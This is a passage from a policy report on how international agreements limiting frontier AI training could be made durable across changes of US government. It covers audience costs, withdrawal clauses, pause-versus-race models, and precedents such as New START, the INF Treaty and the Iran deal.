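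Audience costs, the political penalties leaders face at home for breaking public promises, are usually expected to hold a government to an agreement. But Patell and Guest think it unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Foreign governments might also be unable to deter a broken promise. They normally punish one by refusing to cooperate later, and a country that dominated the world would need their cooperation less. In the researchers' mathematical model, an aggressive government is deterred only by a penalty at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise, and with AI that gain could be enormous.

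They also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that points the other way. In May 2024, Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Reading this lowered the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the share fell by 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

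The result suggests that a broken promise damages a country's reputation abroad, and that rivals judge it more harshly than friends do. If Chinese people reason like these Americans, a president who abandoned one AI agreement would find it harder to get another. But Takei asked people to judge a foreign country, so the experiment does not show whether American voters would punish their own president. The broken commitment also did not make respondents significantly less willing to work with China's government.

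Experiments disagree about whether voters punish their own leaders for breaking a commitment to peace. Jack Levy and his colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, and Kai Quek reported a similar reaction in 2017 to a leader who broke a commitment to peace. When Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the Levy experiment, they did not find this penalty. The penalty can reassure another country only if people there know about it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, an experiment with 1,404 Americans, respondents recognised that a foreign leader would lose support at home for backing down from a threat.

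The doubts that Patell and Guest raise are most serious for an agreement that one side could break for a decisive gain. Nobody would gain much by ignoring the AI incident channel, so even a small penalty might be enough to protect it. A training cap falls between these two cases. The more confident a president was that a few months of unrestricted training would bring lasting superiority, the less any loss of reputation would matter.

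### How long a promise has to last

A sincere promise can still fail because other people take over the government. Patell and Guest call it a "type shift" when a government that prefers restraint becomes one that would exploit its advantage. New officials may want different things, and the same officials may become more ambitious as their power grows. Patell and Guest suggest appointing people with a record of restraint and holding regular talks so that a rival can check whether intentions have changed.

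In their model, the rival should hold back only if *p*, the chance that the restrained government turns aggressive, is no greater than *c*/*V*. Here *c* is the rival's loss from starting a conflict now, and *V* is its larger loss if the other side later exploits its advantage.

With invented values of 20 for *c* and 100 for *V*, China would hold back as long as it put the chance of an aggressive turn at 20 per cent or less. If each American election carried a 10 per cent chance of such a turn, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent over two elections and about 27 per cent over three. China would therefore hold back if the promise had to last through two elections, but not if it had to last through three.

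China might not need American restraint to last longer than eight years. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up in AI or gain some other advantage, after which it would no longer depend on that restraint. They also note that rivals may doubt whether AI can bring decisive superiority, which makes them easier to reassure. It therefore matters less that American promises may not last. An agreement that kept both countries calm for eight years and then collapsed could still have succeeded if the dangerous period was over by then.

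### A pause that neither side wants to leave

Reputation matters less if keeping the agreement is in each country's own interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that must choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. They assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for everyone. The choice depends on how large a lead one state has, how much winning is worth, how uncertain the technology is and how bad it would be to lose control of it.

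A simplified version with invented odds shows the main idea. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and losing control is worth −*C*. If both sides pause, a country has an even chance of eventually winning, so the pause is worth 0.5 to it. If it races while the other side pauses, it has a 15 per cent risk of losing control, but otherwise its chance of winning could rise to 90 per cent. Racing would then be worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C*. This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.8, so a government that regards losing control as twice as bad as victory is good would keep to the pause without any threat of punishment.

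Such a pause would last only as long as the fear of losing control did. If a new president thought that *C* was 1, racing would be worth about 0.62 and the United States would leave. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a stable pause look limited now, but argue that surveys and statements by experts show this fear rising. They also describe a case in which both governments prefer a joint pause but still race, because each fears being the only one to stop. Inspections would help in that case by letting each side see that the other had stopped.

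### The terms on which a country could leave

Negotiators can plan for a change of heart by writing rules for leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a limit on the computing power that companies use for training might end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed and that some other country could still build advanced AI. He recommends:

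- a first period of five years, with the limit already in force
- a new organisation that uses those years to propose when governments could safely relax the limit
- an extension of two years if the members cannot agree on its proposals, or an end to the agreement
- a right for any member to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice

Finke chose four months by imagining that a country outside the agreement had obtained enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before that country could start training. The INF Treaty faced a similar problem. Trump complained that it barred the United States from building missiles that China could still build.

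The proposed notice period is short by past standards. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, the Paris Agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years, though New START required only three months.

A short notice period makes an agreement easier to sign, because a government that changes its assessment of AI can leave soon afterward. It also gives the other side little time to react. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States gave notice and then trained without limits, China would have four months to prepare for a race it would start from behind. China might therefore ask for longer notice than the United States wanted.

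Allowing withdrawal only after extraordinary events is a weak safeguard, because in most such treaties the country that wants to leave decides whether those events have occurred. North Korea cited American hostility when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many governments still refuse to recognise its departure, but that did not stop it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could build advanced AI.

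The five-year term in Finke's plan creates a different weakness, because opponents would only have to prevent an agreement on what comes next, whereas a president has to take the blame for leaving a treaty with no end date. At least one American presidential election would fall within any five-year period, so a president who had campaigned against the limit might help decide whether to renew it. Finke also warns that companies expecting the limit to expire could spend its last months preparing to train larger models and concentrate their lobbying on the renewal.

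One advantage of a fixed term is that it schedules a negotiation, which gives a dissatisfied member an alternative to leaving. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with a limited term were more likely to end in renegotiation. Governments would probably need to rewrite a limit on AI training within a few years anyway, because AI changes quickly.

### Choosing between easy acceptance and long life

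Many features that help a president get an agreement accepted also help a successor end it. The table compares the main options from Washington's point of view.

| Feature | Effect on acceptance | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Harder, because 34 senators can block it | Longer life on average, though a president may still leave alone |
| Executive agreement or political commitment | Easier, because no vote is necessary | Weaker, because the next president needs no vote either |
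| Visible reciprocity | Easier, because equal steps look fair | Stronger while both comply, weaker once one falls short |
| Hawkish endorsers | Easier, but the president may pay a ratification premium | Stronger, because critics must attack their own side's experts |
| Verification | Easier for those who fear cheating, harder for those who fear inspectors | Stronger against false suspicion |
| Short renewable term | Easier, because the commitment looks like a trial | Weaker, because the deal ends unless the members act |
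| Costs in the early steps | Harder, because the losses come before the benefits | Stronger if leaving cannot recover them |

Endorsements from hawks seem to offer the best combination of political cover and durability. Thirteen Republican senators voted for New START, and Trump stayed in it throughout his first term even though he disliked it. He did not extend it, but it was still in force when Biden took office, and Biden agreed a five-year extension with Russia within weeks. Trump withdrew from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, which had no comparable Republican support. The comparison is suggestive at best, because New START also limited an arsenal that Americans feared. Tightening chip controls to win over hawks would also give China less reason to stay in an AI agreement.

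Visible reciprocity can hurt an agreement as well as help it. In the tariff experiment by Yeung and Quek, Americans were much less approving when China matched only half of their country's concession. A schedule of matching steps on AI would give each public repeated chances to notice a shortfall, and opponents could use a shortfall to demand withdrawal. Taking steps simultaneously would reduce this risk, because neither country would have to wait for the other to respond.

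Verification protects an agreement from false accusations of cheating, but not from a president who dislikes its terms. The United States left the Iran deal despite the inspectors' favourable reports. It justified leaving the INF Treaty with its own finding that Russia was cheating. An agreement that exposes real violations may therefore end sooner than one nobody can check, and still do more good.

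Early sacrifices bind a country to an agreement only if leaving would not reverse them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not get back the missiles they had destroyed under the INF Treaty when it ended. Few sacrifices in AI are as hard to reverse, because a company that deletes a model still knows how to build another. Patell and Guest add that a sacrifice that can't be recovered whatever happens reveals little about a country's intentions, because an aggressive government would also make it to lull its rivals.

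One proposal is for a country to put up a deposit that it keeps by complying and loses by breaking its word. For example, the United States could place many AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Its proponents concede that such schemes lie far outside ordinary policy and that the United States is very unlikely to accept one today. A president who struggled to defend an equal limit on AI training would find it no easier to defend sending chips abroad as collateral.

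The Iran deal contained a milder automatic penalty, which Patell and Guest cite as a partial precedent. If a member reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. The United States tried to use this rule in 2020, after leaving the deal, but most of the Council rejected its right to do so. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed, brought the sanctions back in September 2025. But the penalty applied only to Iran. The United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving, and China would be unlikely to accept such a one-sided arrangement on AI.

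A domestic law could give an agreement some protection from the next president. The Congressional Research Service (2015) notes that many treaties and executive agreements need legislation before courts can apply them. A training cap would bind private companies, so Congress would probably have to pass such a law. If a later president left the agreement, the law would remain in force until Congress repealed it. But the president could decline to enforce it, as Trump did in 2025 with the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban.

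Commitments that are easy to accept are generally easy to abandon, but those that require very little are a partial exception. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons commits a president only to avoiding something few would want to do, so a successor gains little by renouncing it. The Geneva dialogue on AI, by contrast, required officials to arrange and attend meetings, and it lapsed once an administration with other priorities took over. The new incident channel will need staff, tests and an agreed list of incidents, so neglect is a more likely threat to it than formal withdrawal.

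Governments could also begin with a commitment that is easy to accept and add the demanding terms later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to study damage to the ozone layer but required no cuts in emissions. Two years later, many of the same governments agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol, which the US Senate approved with no votes against. Finke borrows part of this method, but he thinks AI moves too fast for governments to study it first and limit it later. He would set the limit at the start and later settle only the rules for relaxing it, so a president would have to accept the hardest part of the agreement first.
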